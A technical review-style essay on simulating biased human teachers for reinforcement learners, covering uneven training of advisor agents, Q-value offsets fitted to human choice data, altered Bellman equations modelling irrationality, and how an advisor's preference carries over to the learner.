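Montello, Davis and colleagues (2023), in *The symmetry and asymmetry of pedestrian route choice*, used GPS watches to track 52 students on a campus walk. The students walked in both directions between two pairs of places, at different times. They took a different route back more often than ordinary variation between routes could explain. However, students who did this for one pair did not consistently do it for the other, which is a reason not to treat the tendency as a fixed trait of a simulated teacher. Montello and colleagues also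 cite phone records from more than 6,000 pedestrians around Boston, in which nearly 15% of trips followed a different route in the other direction. Such trips were more common when the alternative routes were all nearly as short as the shortest one.

None of these travellers was teaching. Some of their preferences might carry over to teaching, since telling a robot to go straight on saves the teacher effort too. But a teacher may avoid the easiest route to make the goal clearer, as the demonstrators did in Ho and colleagues' experiments. Researchers could test this directly by having the same people choose routes for themselves and then for a learner.

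Even if the preferences carry over, an average doesn't determine how each teacher behaves. Suppose 70% of the choices at a fork are for the left corridor. A simulation could give every teacher a 70% chance of saying left, or make 70% of teachers always say left and the rest always say right. Both versions match the average, but a learner whose teacher always says left never gets a suggestion to try the right corridor. Brunyé and colleagues' results suggest that people do differ. When the start lay directly east or west of the destination, the share of flat routes had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across participants, though part of that spread must be chance.

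## Building a biased advisor by uneven training

An agent that learns a task by trial and error can end up knowing some parts of it much better than others, without anyone planning this. Cruz and colleagues used such agents as advisors. They trained 100 agents to clean a table, looked at which route each favoured, and had two of them teach new learners. They wanted to know what makes a good teacher and did not set out to imitate people, but Bignold and colleagues later described the advisor in this experiment as a simulated user with cognitive bias.

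### The table-cleaning task

The simulated robot stands in front of a table whose left and right sides are both dirty. A cup is on one side, and a sponge is at a third position called home. The robot has seven actions. It can move its hand to any of the three positions, pick up an object, put it down, wipe, or abort and start again. It can hold only one object at a time and may put the sponge down only at home. A serious mistake, such as trying to wipe the side where the cup is, ends the attempt with a reward of −1. Finishing the job gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives −0.01. The discount factor is 0.9, as in the two-corridor task.

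The task has 53 states, which describe what the robot holds, where its hand and the cup are, and which sides are clean. Two paths lead to a clean table: path A with 23 states and path B with 31. The rules imply that it is quicker to wipe the empty side first, because the robot then moves the cup only once and needs 13 actions in total. If it starts by moving the cup, it has to move it back later and needs 18. (The counts of 23 and 31 presumably include states that the robot enters only on a detour.)

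Discounted to the start and after step penalties, a run without mistakes has a return of 0.21 on path A and 0.08 on path B. An agent that settles on path B therefore gets about 60% less than it would on path A.

Each agent made 3,000 attempts, using a learning rate of 0.3 and the ε-greedy rule with ε = 0.1. Its Q-values started as random numbers between 0 and 1. The agents learned by SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that replaces max Q(s′, a′) in the update with the Q-value of the action the agent takes next. The agent's own random moves therefore lower its SARSA values, and they lower them more on a longer path.

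Some agents took path A most of the time, and Cruz and colleagues call them specialist-A agents. Specialist-B agents mostly took path B, and polymath agents had explored both about equally. The paper doesn't report how many of the 100 were of each kind. It describes one representative of each:

| Advisor | Mean visits per state | Spread of visits (standard deviation) | Spread divided by mean | Mean reward per attempt | Total reward |
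|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist-A | 1,121 | 1,571 | 1.40 | 0.111 | 333 |
| Specialist-B | 1,561 | 1,629 | 1.04 | −0.178 | −535 |
| Polymath | 1,308 | 948 | 0.73 | −0.004 | −13 |

The rewards are low because they cover all of training, including the early failures. Random exploration also lowers them considerably in this task. With ε = 0.1, even an agent that knew the best action in every state would complete the 13 actions of path A without a random deviation only 31% of the time, and the 18 actions of path B 20% of the time.

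### Choosing the advisor

The specialist-A agent collected the most reward, but it did so by repeating one route. Cruz and colleagues argue that such an agent can't give good advice in states away from that route, and that a good advisor needs evenly distributed experience. For each agent i, they calculated σᵢ, the standard deviation of the number of visits across states, and chose the agent with the smallest value:

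T* = argmin σᵢ

This rule picks the polymath, but the standard deviation also grows with total experience. Suppose one agent has gone left 60 times and right 40 times, and another has gone left 600 times and right 400 times. Their experience is equally lopsided, but the standard deviations are 10 and 100, so the rule picks the less experienced agent. Dividing each standard deviation by that agent's mean number of visits gives 0.2 for both.

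All the table-cleaning agents made the same number of attempts, but attempts along path B take longer. If the averages cover all 53 states, specialist-A made about 20 visits per attempt and specialist-B about 28. Dividing by the mean corrects for this difference. The polymath still has the most even experience, but specialist-A now has the least even, instead of specialist-B. That fits the visit records, in which specialist-A never entered some states.

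Evenly spread experience doesn't guarantee skill either. Cruz and colleagues write that a good trainer should also collect reward, but their formula includes neither reward nor a minimum number of visits. In the two-corridor task, an agent that has been down each corridor once has even experience. But if its Q-values started at zero, they are still zero for both choices at the fork, so it has no basis for recommending one over the other.

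The specialists' Q-values reflect their lack of experience in parts of the state space. On a colour map of specialist-A's values, one whole region looks uniform, which Cruz and colleagues take to mean that the agent hasn't learned which action to prefer there. Specialist-B has a similar region, where it has learned much less than the other two agents.

An advisor with blank regions may still give advice in them. Most researchers have the advisor recommend the action with the highest Q-value, according to *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas, 2017). In a state the advisor has never visited, the seven Q-values are still the random numbers it started with, so it recommends the action with the highest starting value every time the learner reaches that state. Because this advice is arbitrary but persistent, the advisor is more like the teacher who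 wrongly believes a door is locked than a careless one. A second advisor with different starting numbers would recommend different actions. If all the values start at zero instead, the advice depends on how the program breaks ties, and a program that takes the first action on its list would recommend that action throughout the region.

A person who doesn't know part of a task may well give no advice about it, like the simulated users with limited knowledge in *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning*. A trained specialist could do the same if it gave advice only in states it had visited at least, say, fifty times. Importance advising, another known rule, would be less reliable here. It allows advice only when the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values in a state exceeds a threshold. If the Q-values of seven actions start as random numbers between 0 and 1, that gap averages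 0.75 before any training, so the advisor could treat a state it has never visited as important.

### What the learners gained

Cruz and colleagues gave one group of 100 learners the specialist-A advisor and another group the polymath, both with an availability of 0.25. The specialist's learners improved faster than agents without an advisor, but collected only slightly more reward, and after 400 attempts the two groups were similar. The polymath's learners improved faster still and reached a higher reward. They also differed less from one another in how often they visited each state. The likely reason is that beginners wander into all parts of the task, and specialist-A can't help them on path B.

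Specialisation changed the advisor's accuracy as well as any preference it had, so we can't conclude that a preference for one path makes an advisor worse. The polymath knows both paths, but if its Q-values are roughly right, it also recommends path A at the start, since path A gives more reward. The two advisors may have given the same advice at that point and differed only in how good their advice was elsewhere. Separating the effect of preference from that of accuracy would take advisors matched for accuracy.

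The experiment also used only one advisor of each kind. Using 100 learners reduces the effect of chance on the learners' results, but every learner in a group had the same advisor, so some of the difference between groups could come from peculiarities of those two advisors. There are no results for an advisor that favours the worse path, because Specialist-B didn't teach. The researchers also didn't compare the advisors with people. The results give good reason to think that uneven experience can make a program a poor teacher, but they don't show whether people with uneven experience give similar advice.

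Fachantidis and colleagues provide independent evidence that the best performer isn't necessarily the best teacher. They trained six agents to play Pac-Man and had each of them advise beginners at every fourth step, up to 1,000 times. Five used Q-learning with different discounts. The sixth used R-learning, which uses the average reward per step instead of a discount. It had the lowest average score when playing alone, 2,493 points compared with 3,634 for the best player, but its advice improved every type of student.

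They then trained 30 more Q-learning teachers with identical settings. These teachers still learned different policies, because the game is partly random and each had different experiences. Drawing conclusions about a type of advisor therefore requires several examples of it. Teachers whose own scores varied less, relative to their average, tended to have better students, but the correlation was weak (−0.3). The correlation between teachers' average scores and their students' performance was just as large (0.3), but narrowly missed statistical significance. These results don't directly test the rule that picked the polymath, because they measure variation in scores rather than in visits to states.

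### Availability, accuracy and obedience

Cruz and colleagues also varied how often the advisor gave advice, how often the advice was right, and the probability that the learner followed the advice it received. They introduced this last setting, called obedience, because people don't always follow advice. When obedience is zero, the learner uses none of the advice.

Accuracy mattered most. With an availability of 0.25 and perfect accuracy, learners collected much more reward than they did alone, even if they followed only a quarter of the advice. With an accuracy of 0.75, they did no better than without an advisor. Most of the improvement came between an accuracy of 0.8, where advice barely helped, and 0.95, where it helped almost as much as perfect advice.

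The number of steps in the task helps explain this. Over 13 actions, a learner that receives advice on a quarter of its steps and always obeys it has a 49% chance of following at least one wrong suggestion if accuracy is 0.8, and a 15% chance if accuracy is 0.95. One wrong suggestion can end the attempt with a reward of −1. The critical accuracy therefore depends on the task. Mesto and Cruz (2025), in *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, put the minimum at 0.6 for a grid task with a moving goal, although their advisors recommended the worst available action whenever they were wrong. A wrong step in a grid may delay the learner only slightly.

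Raising availability from 0.25 to 0.5, 0.75 or 1 made little difference to learners in the table-cleaning task, and at an accuracy of 0.75, more advice slightly reduced the reward. The timing of advice may matter more than its frequency. Cruz, Wueppen and colleagues compared several ways of advising in a simulated cleaning task and found that an advisor that corrects mistakes does better than one that gives advice at random moments (*Agent-advising Approaches in an Interactive Reinforcement Learning Scenario*).

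Learners that followed a quarter of the advice did best when much of it was wrong, and fully obedient learners did best when it was right. The learner ignores advice at random, so it is as likely to ignore a good suggestion as a bad one, although Cruz and colleagues present obedience as a way for the learner to protect itself from bad advice. If the program draws both settings independently at each step, an availability of 1 with an obedience of 0.25 has the same effect as an availability of 0.25 with an obedience of 1, because the learner follows advice on a quarter of its steps either way.

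The mistakes in these tests are also random, whereas a specialist's mistakes are concentrated in the part of the task it doesn't know. A specialist with an overall accuracy of 0.95 could therefore do more harm than the tests suggest, or very little if the learner never leaves the part the specialist knows.

### Why learning settles on one path

Specialists emerge because an agent's early luck affects what it experiences later. *Sequential sampling without comparison to boundary through model-free reinforcement learning* (2024) follows the first part of this process in a table of Q-values. The agent watches a signal and has to decide whether it points left or right, or wait for more information. All values start at zero, so the agent prefers neither direction until it happens to choose one, which then becomes its preferred choice. When a later signal points the other way, that choice turns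 out to be wrong and its value falls. The two-corridor task has no such correction, because going left is always rewarded.

The agent also gathers its own data, so an agent that prefers left mostly collects experience of the left corridor. In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) analysed how this interacts with the way an agent stores what it learns. If different parts of a task share the parameters of a neural network, improvement in one part can stall or reverse learning in another. This doesn't happen with a table, because updating one entry doesn't change the others. The right corridor's entry may be wrong for a long time, but it doesn't get worse while the agent is in the left corridor.

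Some methods have no Q-values and adjust the probabilities of actions directly, and there the imbalance can feed on itself. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, studied one of these, called GRPO, which researchers use to train language models on problems with checkable answers. It samples a batch of K attempts and makes the ones that score above the batch average more likely. For two correct solutions, here left and right, the expected change after one update is:

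E[Δ log(p_left / p_right)] = η A K (p_left − p_right)

Here η is the learning rate and A is the credit for each correct attempt. When left and right each have a probability of 50%, the expected change is zero. But a batch of eight correct attempts has an uneven split 73% of the time, and the more common solution then gets more credit. Once left is ahead, the expected change raises its probability further, and the effect grows with the lead. If the probability of going right falls to 1%, only about 8% of batches contain an attempt that went right, so right hardly ever gets credit. In a small test environment with three correct answers, Lochab and colleagues started from equal probabilities and found that training settled on one of them arbitrarily.

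Most table-cleaning agents that missed the better path presumably did so simply because they had little experience of it. An agent that has learned path B and tries the first step of path A enters states where its value estimates are inaccurate, and it will probably fail before it finds the remaining actions. Early luck can therefore make an agent keep preferring a path that gives much less reward.

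The starting Q-values affect how likely an agent is to become a specialist. If they are zero, an agent in the two-corridor task can get stuck on the left after a few early trips there. If they all start at 1, with a learning rate of 1, the first trip left lowers the value of left to 0.9. Right is still at 1, so the agent goes right next, and that value falls to 0.9 too. After three trips down each corridor, both values reach the correct 0.729. Low starting values are therefore better for producing specialists, and high ones for producing polymaths.

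### Training a specialist on purpose

Training many agents and keeping the lopsided ones works only if training produces enough of them. A researcher can also cause the imbalance by stopping training early, restricting where the advisor starts, or blocking a path.

Stopping training early is the simplest method, but the researcher has to stop while the agent is biased. When an agent's first attempts at the two-corridor task all go left, it starts to prefer left only after the fourth attempt, and with ε = 0.1 the preference lasts for about eighty more attempts on average. Which corridor the agent comes to prefer also depends on chance, so the researcher must train several agents and choose among them.

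In a larger task, stopping early mainly makes an advisor less skilled. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, give an example from Overcooked, a game in which two players cook soup together. A common method prepares an agent for human partners by training it with other agents. Earlier versions of those agents are included to represent less skilled players. In one kitchen, players could make onion or tomato soup, and tomato soup took many extra moves. All the training partners learned to make onion soup. The earlier versions were worse at it, but none represented a person who dislikes onions. When a partner collected tomatoes, the trained agent kept adding onions, and the mixed soup was worthless.

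Restricting the starting states lets the researcher control the direction of the bias. The advisor could begin most of its attempts one step inside the left corridor. After three of these, the action there has its correct value of 0.81. The first time the advisor goes left from the fork, the value of going left rises to 0.729, while the value of going right would need four visits to rise. This reasonably imitates someone who has worked mostly in one part of a building. Some attempts must still begin at the fork, or the advisor will learn the values inside the corridor but no preference for entering it.

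In one experiment, Mesto and Cruz trained five teachers to reach the same corner of a grid. Each teacher had its own starting square and rate of exploration, so that the teachers would give different advice. Each also had a different reward function, so it is impossible to tell how much the starting squares contributed.

Blocking the right corridor during training produces the most dependable preference, but its strength depends on how the program handles the block. If the program removes "go right" from the list of actions, the value of going right stays at 0. If the agent can try to go right but bumps into a closed door, it uses up a step and stays at the fork. The value of going right then becomes 0.9 × 0.729, or 0.656, the same as for a corridor that is one step longer. An advisor that chooses by softmax with β = 10 would say "left" 99.9% of the time in the first case and only 67% of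 the time in the second. The first advisor is like a person who has never heard of the right corridor, and the second is like one who believes it is locked. In both cases, the researcher has to stop the advisor from learning before opening the corridor, because further learning may correct the bias.

All of these methods create a preference by withholding experience. In the two-corridor task, the advisor's accuracy remains perfect because a learner inside a corridor can only move forward. In the table-cleaning task, every state has seven possible actions, so an advisor without experience of a path will often recommend the wrong action there. To get an advisor that advises accurately on both paths but still favours one, a researcher has to change its Q-values directly.

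## Building a biased advisor by changing its Q-values

Bignold and colleagues proposed biasing an advisor's Q-values to give it a preference among equivalent paths, but they didn't specify which values to change, by how much, or how the advisor should turn them into advice. We can work out all three for the two-corridor task because it is small.

### Adding an offset at the fork

The procedure starts with an unbiased advisor that has correct Q-values for both corridors. In a larger task, training tends to leave small differences between the Q-values of equivalent actions, and the researcher should even them out first. With β = 20, a leftover difference of 0.02 would make the advisor recommend one corridor 60% of the time.

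The researcher then adds a number δ (delta), the offset, to the Q-value of going left at the fork and changes nothing else. With δ = 0.05, the table contains 0.779 for left and 0.729 for right. Each time the learner reaches the fork, the advisor picks its suggestion by softmax:

P(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [Q(left) + δ − Q(right)]))

Here Q(left) and Q(right) are the values before the change. They are equal, so the advice depends only on the product βδ. With β = 20, an obedient learner goes left 73% of the time if the offset is 0.05 and 88% of the time if it is 0.1.

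Most simulated advisors recommend the action with the highest Q-value. Such an advisor recommends "left" every time for any positive δ, so the researcher can choose the direction of the preference but not its strength.

The offset must be added to only one action. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, points out that softmax, ε-greedy and greedy selection all depend on the differences between Q-values in a state. Adding 0.05 to both left and right would therefore leave the advice at 50%. Raising the Q-values of later states in the left corridor wouldn't bias the advice either, because there is only one action to recommend there.

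Psychologists use the same formula to describe choices. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) adds a "side bias" to the value of the left-hand slot machine in a simulated gambling task. *Sustained MK-801 induced deficit in a novel probabilistic reversal learning task* includes a model that adds a constant to the value of one of two levers on every trial. These models describe individuals choosing for themselves, so they support the form of the offset but don't show how large it should be for a teacher.

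### Fitting the offset to a person's advice

If a human teacher recommends left on a share p of visits to the fork, solving the softmax formula for δ gives the offset that reproduces this share:

δ = ln(p / (1 − p)) / β

If a teacher says "left" 70% of the time and β is 20, δ is 0.042. Estimating δ reliably takes many visits. If the teacher says "left" on 7 of 10 visits, the estimate is 0.042, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.031 to 0.132, so the teacher may prefer right. With 70 of 100 visits, the interval narrows to between 0.020 and 0.066. If the teacher says "left" every time, the formula gives an infinite δ, and the researcher can only conclude that δ is large.

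Guitart-Masip, Talmi and Dolan (2010), in *Conditioned associations and economic decision biases*, fitted an offset of this kind to people choosing between a certain sum of money and a gamble. Both options had the same expected value, so the researchers could leave out β and calculate each person's offset as ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the proportion of choices in which the person took the certain sum. The offset averaged 0.53, 0.41 and 0.15 in three experiments with 16 to 20 people each. An offset of 0.53 means taking the certain sum 63% of the time, and 0.15 means taking it 54% of the time. For an advisor with β = 20, these offsets would correspond to values of δ from about 0.008 to 0.027.

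The preference also depended on pictures that were irrelevant to the choice. Participants had learned to associate some pictures with winning or losing money, and putting one behind the certain sum could make them more or less likely to take it. The full model, which included this effect, predicted many participants' choices hardly better than chance, so its offsets describe the preference only roughly.

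A researcher can't estimate β and δ separately from advice given at a fork with two equally long corridors. An advisor with β = 20 and δ = 0.05 says "left" 73% of the time there, and so does one with β = 200 and δ = 0.005. The researcher has to make one corridor longer to tell the two advisors apart.

### When the favoured corridor is worse

Suppose the left corridor now takes five actions instead of four. Going left is worth 0.656 and going right is still worth 0.729, a difference of 0.073. An advisor that recommends the highest value keeps giving correct advice until δ exceeds 0.073, and after that it is always wrong at the fork. Under softmax the advice gets worse gradually:

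| Advisor | Says "left" when the corridors are equal | Says "left" when left is one step longer |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, β = 20, δ = 0 | 50% | 19% |
| Softmax, β = 20, δ = 0.05 | 73% | 39% |
| Softmax, β = 20, δ = 0.1 | 88% | 63% |
| Softmax, β = 200, δ = 0.005 | 73% | Almost never |
| Highest value, δ = 0.05 | 100% | 0% |
| Highest value, δ = 0.1 | 100% | 100% |

An advisor with a large β and a small δ shows its preference only when the corridors are almost equally good. With a smaller β and a larger δ, the preference persists even when following it leaves the learner worse off. A researcher can estimate a human teacher's β by calculating ln(p / (1 − p)) at both forks and dividing the difference by 0.073. The shares of 73% and 39% give a β of 20. If the teacher never says "left" at the unequal fork, the researcher learns only that β is large.

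The researcher should estimate β and δ together. When Wilson and Collins simulated people with a side bias and fitted a model that left the bias out, they estimated β and the learning rate poorly, because the model treated a systematic preference as noise. Both estimates improved greatly once the model included the bias.

Softmax can also cause mistakes in states where the advisor has no offset. Suppose a state has seven actions, the best has a Q-value of 0.729, and each of the others wastes two steps. An advisor with β = 20 recommends the best action only 73% of the time. In the table-cleaning task, advice that was 75% accurate didn't help learners, so this advisor might be useless because of these mistakes rather than its preference. A simple remedy is to use softmax only at the fork and recommend the highest-valued action everywhere else.

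The same offset also has more effect when the reward is further away. In the original task, an offset of 0.05 is too small to make a highest-value advisor recommend a corridor that is one step longer. But if the right corridor took 20 actions, going right would be worth only 0.135, and the advisor would recommend the left corridor even if it were four steps longer. A researcher can instead multiply the favoured action's value, so that the advisor accepts the same detour however far away the reward is. Multiplying by 1.15, for example, makes a highest-value advisor accept one extra step but not two.

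### Keeping the offset in place

If the advisor keeps learning, it gradually loses the offset. Each time it goes left, the Q-learning update moves that action's value back towards 0.9 × 0.81, or 0.729. At a learning rate of 0.3, which Cruz and colleagues used for their advisors, each update removes 30% of the remaining offset. After ten updates, an offset of 0.05 has shrunk to 0.05 × 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.001, and the advisor recommends left only 51% of the time.

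While the offset lasts, learning can also spread it to earlier states. If there were a step before the fork, the update would raise its value by up to 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.045. An advisor with a choice at that step might then recommend going to the fork over an equally good route that avoids it. The researcher therefore has to freeze the table, switching off all further updates, before adding the offset.

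Another solution is to store the offset separately and add it only when the advisor chooses what to recommend. *Acute stress selectively impairs learning to act* models people this way, with Q-values that change through experience and a separate action bias that doesn't affect what they have learned. If the left corridor stops giving rewards, an advisor with a frozen table keeps recommending left 73% of the time, like someone acting out of habit. An advisor that is still learning lowers the value of left towards 0, and an offset of 0.05 is then far too small to matter.

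A researcher can also change the advisor's reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) models a demonstrator as someone who follows the true reward plus a personal deviation. If the advisor gets a private bonus of 0.05 for entering the left corridor, it learns a value of 0.779 for going left, and further learning maintains that value. But the bonus also affects the values of earlier states. And if the advisor could step back to the fork, any bonus above 0.17 would make it more valuable to walk in and out of the left corridor forever than to fetch the reward.

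To simulate a habit, a researcher can make the preference depend on the advisor's own past choices. Wilson and Collins describe a model that tracks how often someone has recently chosen each option and feeds that record into the softmax rule. With the settings from one of their simulations, an advisor that starts out undecided would repeat its first recommendation 57% of the time, and after a long unbroken run of "left" it would say "left" again 95% of the time. The researcher doesn't choose the direction of the habit, so some advisors come to favour left and others right.

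### Changing how the advisor plans

Adding an offset to an advisor's Q-values creates a preference without modeling its cause. Chan and colleagues instead changed the calculation that produces the Q-values. They were studying how irrationality affects a robot's ability to work out what a person wants, but their simulated people could also serve as advisors.

The calculation uses the Bellman equation, which gives the value V of a state under the best policy:

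V(s) = max Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ r + γ V(s′) ]

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. The sum runs over the possible next states, and the maximum over the actions, so V(s) is the highest Q-value in s. A program can find these values by applying the equation to every state again and again until they stop changing. Chan and colleagues altered one part of the equation at a time:

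| Irrationality | Change to the equation | Effect of the parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | An average that gives each action's value x the weight exp(βx) replaces the maximum, and choices follow softmax | At β = 0 choices are random, and a very large β gives rational choices |
| Illusion of control | P to the power n, rescaled to add up to 1, replaces P | With a large n, the likeliest outcome seems certain; with n near 0, all possible outcomes seem equally likely |
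| Optimism or pessimism | P times exp(ω[r + γV(s′)]), rescaled, replaces P | Good outcomes seem likelier than they are if ω is positive, and bad ones if it is negative |
| Loss aversion | log(1 + x) replaces a gain of x, and −c log(1 + x) replaces a loss of x | A larger c puts more weight on avoiding losses |
| Peak-only valuation | The larger of r and (1 − α)r + αV(s′) replaces r + γV(s′) | At α = 1 only the largest reward on the path counts, and at α = 0 only the next one |
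| Short-sightedness: low discount factor | A smaller γ replaces the true one | At γ = 0 only the next reward counts |
| Short-sightedness: short horizon | The program applies the equation only h times | Rewards more than h steps away don't count |
| Short-sightedness: hyperbolic discounting | (r + V(s′)) / (1 + kV(s′)) replaces r + γV(s′) | A larger k reduces the value of later rewards more |

Hyperbolic discounting reduces a reward's value most at the first step of delay. With k = 1, a reward of 1 is worth 1/2 if it comes one step later, 1/3 after two steps and 1/4 after three. The first step removes half the value, but the third removes only a quarter of what is left. People who discount this way can change their minds as a reward gets closer.

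Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) had earlier simulated two such people in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. The "naive" one doesn't foresee the change of mind, so sets out for a large reward but stops at a smaller one on the way. The "sophisticated" one foresees it and takes a longer, more dangerous route to avoid the temptation. A naive advisor could recommend a corridor at the fork and later tell the learner to stop halfway.

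Researchers also simulate short-sighted teachers who compare clips of behaviour, but they use the word "myopic" inconsistently. In *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from comparisons, a myopic teacher gives more weight to the end of each clip. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026), a myopic teacher gives the end less weight, and a teacher who gives it more weight is called "amnesic". Anyone reusing these teachers needs to check the formula to see which part of the clip gets more weight.

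### Why identical corridors stay tied

None of Chan and colleagues' alterations creates a preference between the two corridors. The last action has the same value in both, because the reward is the same. Each earlier action, back to the fork, also has the same value in both, because the same altered equation is applied to the same numbers. Illusion of control and optimism have no effect, since each action has only one possible outcome. With α = 1, peak-only valuation even gives a corridor that is one step longer the same value as the shorter one, because both lead to a reward of 1.

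The corridors have to differ in some way that the alteration affects. Suppose the left corridor pays 0.9 on the third action, while the right one still pays 1 on the fourth. Both are worth 0.729 at the true discount, so they are equivalent paths, but advisors with altered equations value them differently:

| Advisor, choosing by softmax with β = 20 | Value of left | Value of right | Says "left" |
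|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased, γ = 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 50% |
| Low discount factor, γ = 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.125 | 88% |
| Short horizon, h = 3 | 0.729 | 0 | Almost always |
| Hyperbolic discounting, k = 1 | 0.321 | 0.25 | 81% |
| Peak-only valuation, α = 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 12% |

At this fork, the advisor with γ = 0.5 gives the same advice as one with an offset of 0.1. If the corridors swapped places, the short-sighted advisor would recommend right, because that corridor would now lead to a reward sooner, but the advisor with the offset would still favour left.

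Loss aversion and optimism can each make an advisor prefer one corridor when one of the two is a gamble. Suppose the left corridor always gives a reward of 1, and the right one gives either 2 or nothing with equal probability, with any reward arriving on the fourth action. The logarithm in the loss-aversion formula makes the second unit of reward count for less than the first. An advisor that uses this formula values left at 0.505 and right at 0.400, and recommends the certain reward 89% of the time, although neither corridor involves a loss. A slightly optimistic advisor, with ω = 0.1, overestimates the chance of getting 2 and recommends the gamble 81% of the time.

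A researcher can also apply the alteration to one corridor only. For example, the researcher can calculate the advisor's Q-values as if the door on the right stuck half the time, wasting a step whenever it did. Going right then has a Q-value of 0.693, and the advisor recommends left 67% of the time. This simulates a milder false preconception than the belief that the door is always locked.

### What a biased person can reveal

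Chan and colleagues tested how much an observer could learn about a simulated person's goals from their actions. They generated 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions, where every action could lead to either of two states. The simulated person pursued one of 64 possible rewards for 3, 15 or 30 steps. The observer knew exactly how the person planned, and it calculated the probability of each possible reward from the person's actions.

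Given enough steps, every type of irrationality except loss aversion had at least one setting that gave the observer more information than rational behaviour did. The researchers had expected rational behaviour to be the most informative. With 30 steps, optimism with ω = 3.16 was the most informative, followed by illusion of control with n = 0.1 and noise with β = 10. Despite the name, n = 0.1 represents a person who underestimates their control. If an action works 80% of the time and has two other outcomes with a probability of 10% each, this person thinks it works 38% of the time.

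Irrational behaviour can be more informative than rational behaviour because rational people often do the same thing for different reasons. In a driving simulation, a car had to merge into a lane between two slower cars, and an observer had to infer which of four weights the driver put on keeping up speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged whatever the weight, so the observer learned almost nothing. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead merged when the weight was low and left the road to overtake when it was high. With three steps, the observer gained about one bit of information, as much as from ruling out two of the four weights.

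Chan and colleagues also prove that a noisy person can reveal everything about a reward when a rational one reveals nothing. In their example, one action gives a reward that is a positive whole number and the other gives 0. A rational person always takes the rewarded action, however large the reward is. Someone who chooses by softmax with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time if the reward is 1, 88% if it is 2 and 95% if it is 3. The proof assumes that the observer knows these probabilities exactly. In practice, it could take thousands of choices to distinguish a reward of 5 (99.3%) from a reward of 6 (99.8%).

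A known offset can be informative at the fork in the same way. Suppose the learner knows that the left corridor is longer, but not whether by one step or two. An unbiased advisor that recommends the highest-valued action recommends right either way. An advisor with an offset of 0.1 recommends left if the difference is one step and right if it is two, because two extra steps lower the value by 0.139. A learner that knows about the offset can therefore infer the difference from the advice.

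This benefit depends on having the right model of the person, and the observer did much worse when it modelled irrational people as merely noisy. The right model is hard to find because, as Shah and colleagues explain, any behaviour can come from either an unusual reward or a biased way of planning. A teacher with an offset of 0.05 gives the same advice at the fork as an unbiased teacher who thinks the left corridor's reward is 1.069. Their advice would still be nearly the same if the left corridor were one step longer. With β = 20, the biased teacher would then say "left" 39% of the time and the unbiased one 36%, and it would take thousands of visits to detect the difference.

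Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a similar limit for people who repeatedly choose between options that either pay or don't. Suppose an option pays 60% of the time, and someone mistakes half of their losses for wins. They will behave exactly like an unbiased person whose option pays 80% of the time, so no amount of watching their choices can show whether they are biased. In simulations, programs given up to 800 choices did no better than guessing when they tried to tell such people apart.

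An observer who can intervene may do better, depending on the bias. Biechy and colleagues show that making an option fail repeatedly can expose confirmation bias, because a person who discounts bad news keeps choosing the option after an unbiased person would have given up. The same test can miss a misperception that doesn't depend on the person's existing beliefs. A fitted δ therefore summarizes a teacher's advice under certain conditions but doesn't identify the cause.

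### Control and realism

Offsets give researchers more control than uneven training does. A single number, δ, sets the direction and strength of the preference, and advice in other states stays equally accurate. Researchers can make many advisors that differ only in δ, whereas Cruz and colleagues' specialist and polymath also differed in accuracy.

However, an advisor with an offset poorly imitates someone who lacks experience. It has correct values for the right-hand corridor but still recommends left, as a person might out of taste or habit. Uneven training produces both a preference and the untrained regions that go with inexperience, but the researcher can't adjust the two separately.

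An offset also applies only where the researcher puts it. To imitate a general preference, such as one for routes that start straight, the researcher can add the offset to every route with that feature instead of to one particular path. For the students who chose the straight start 64% of the time, the offset would be 0.029 with β = 20. An advisor with an altered Bellman equation applies its bias to new forks automatically, but the researcher has to calculate the strength of the resulting preference at each one.

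Combining an offset with uneven training could separate the effects of preference and ignorance, which the table-cleaning experiment mixed together. A researcher could train a specialist, record how often it recommends its favoured path, and give a fully trained advisor the offset that produces the same share. If the specialist recommends left 88% of the time, the other advisor needs an offset of 0.1 with β = 20. Both advisors would then give equally biased advice at the fork, but only the specialist would give poor advice elsewhere. Any difference in how well learners do with each advisor would be due to the gaps in the specialist's knowledge.

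## Tracing how an advisor's bias reaches the learner

When an advisor always recommends the left corridor, how much the learner picks up depends on the form of teaching and on what the learner does with the advice afterwards. In the simplest case, a Q-learner whose values all start at zero is at a fork with two equally long corridors.

### Suggested actions

A suggested action usually replaces the learner's own choice, as it does for the student in Mesto and Cruz's experiments. With an availability of 0.25 and full obedience, the learner follows the advisor on a quarter of its visits to the fork and chooses left or right with equal probability on the rest, so at first it goes left 62.5% of the time.

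The preference then grows. With a learning rate of 1, the first corridor that the learner completes four times is the first to get a positive value at the fork. This is the left corridor half the time if the learner chooses at random, and 76% of the time with the advisor. Once left has a positive value, an ε-greedy learner with ε = 0.1 chooses it 95% of the time without advice and 96% with it. If the learner has never tried the right corridor, it needs about 107 more attempts on average to visit it four times, compared with 80 without an advisor. A learner that settled on the right corridor first would need only about 14 attempts to discover the value of going left, because the advisor keeps recommending it.

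With enough exploration, both values reach 0.729. The learner then chooses between the two options with equal probability whenever it gets no advice, so the bias disappears once the advisor leaves.

With a learning rate of 0.3, the bias can last much longer. Each visit moves a value only part of the way towards 0.729, so the corridor with more visits keeps a slightly higher value. After 40 visits, going right has a value of 0.7286, which is 0.0004 short. Because of this small gap, an ε-greedy learner goes left 95% of the time even with no advisor present, while a softmax learner with β = 20 goes left only 50.2% of the time.

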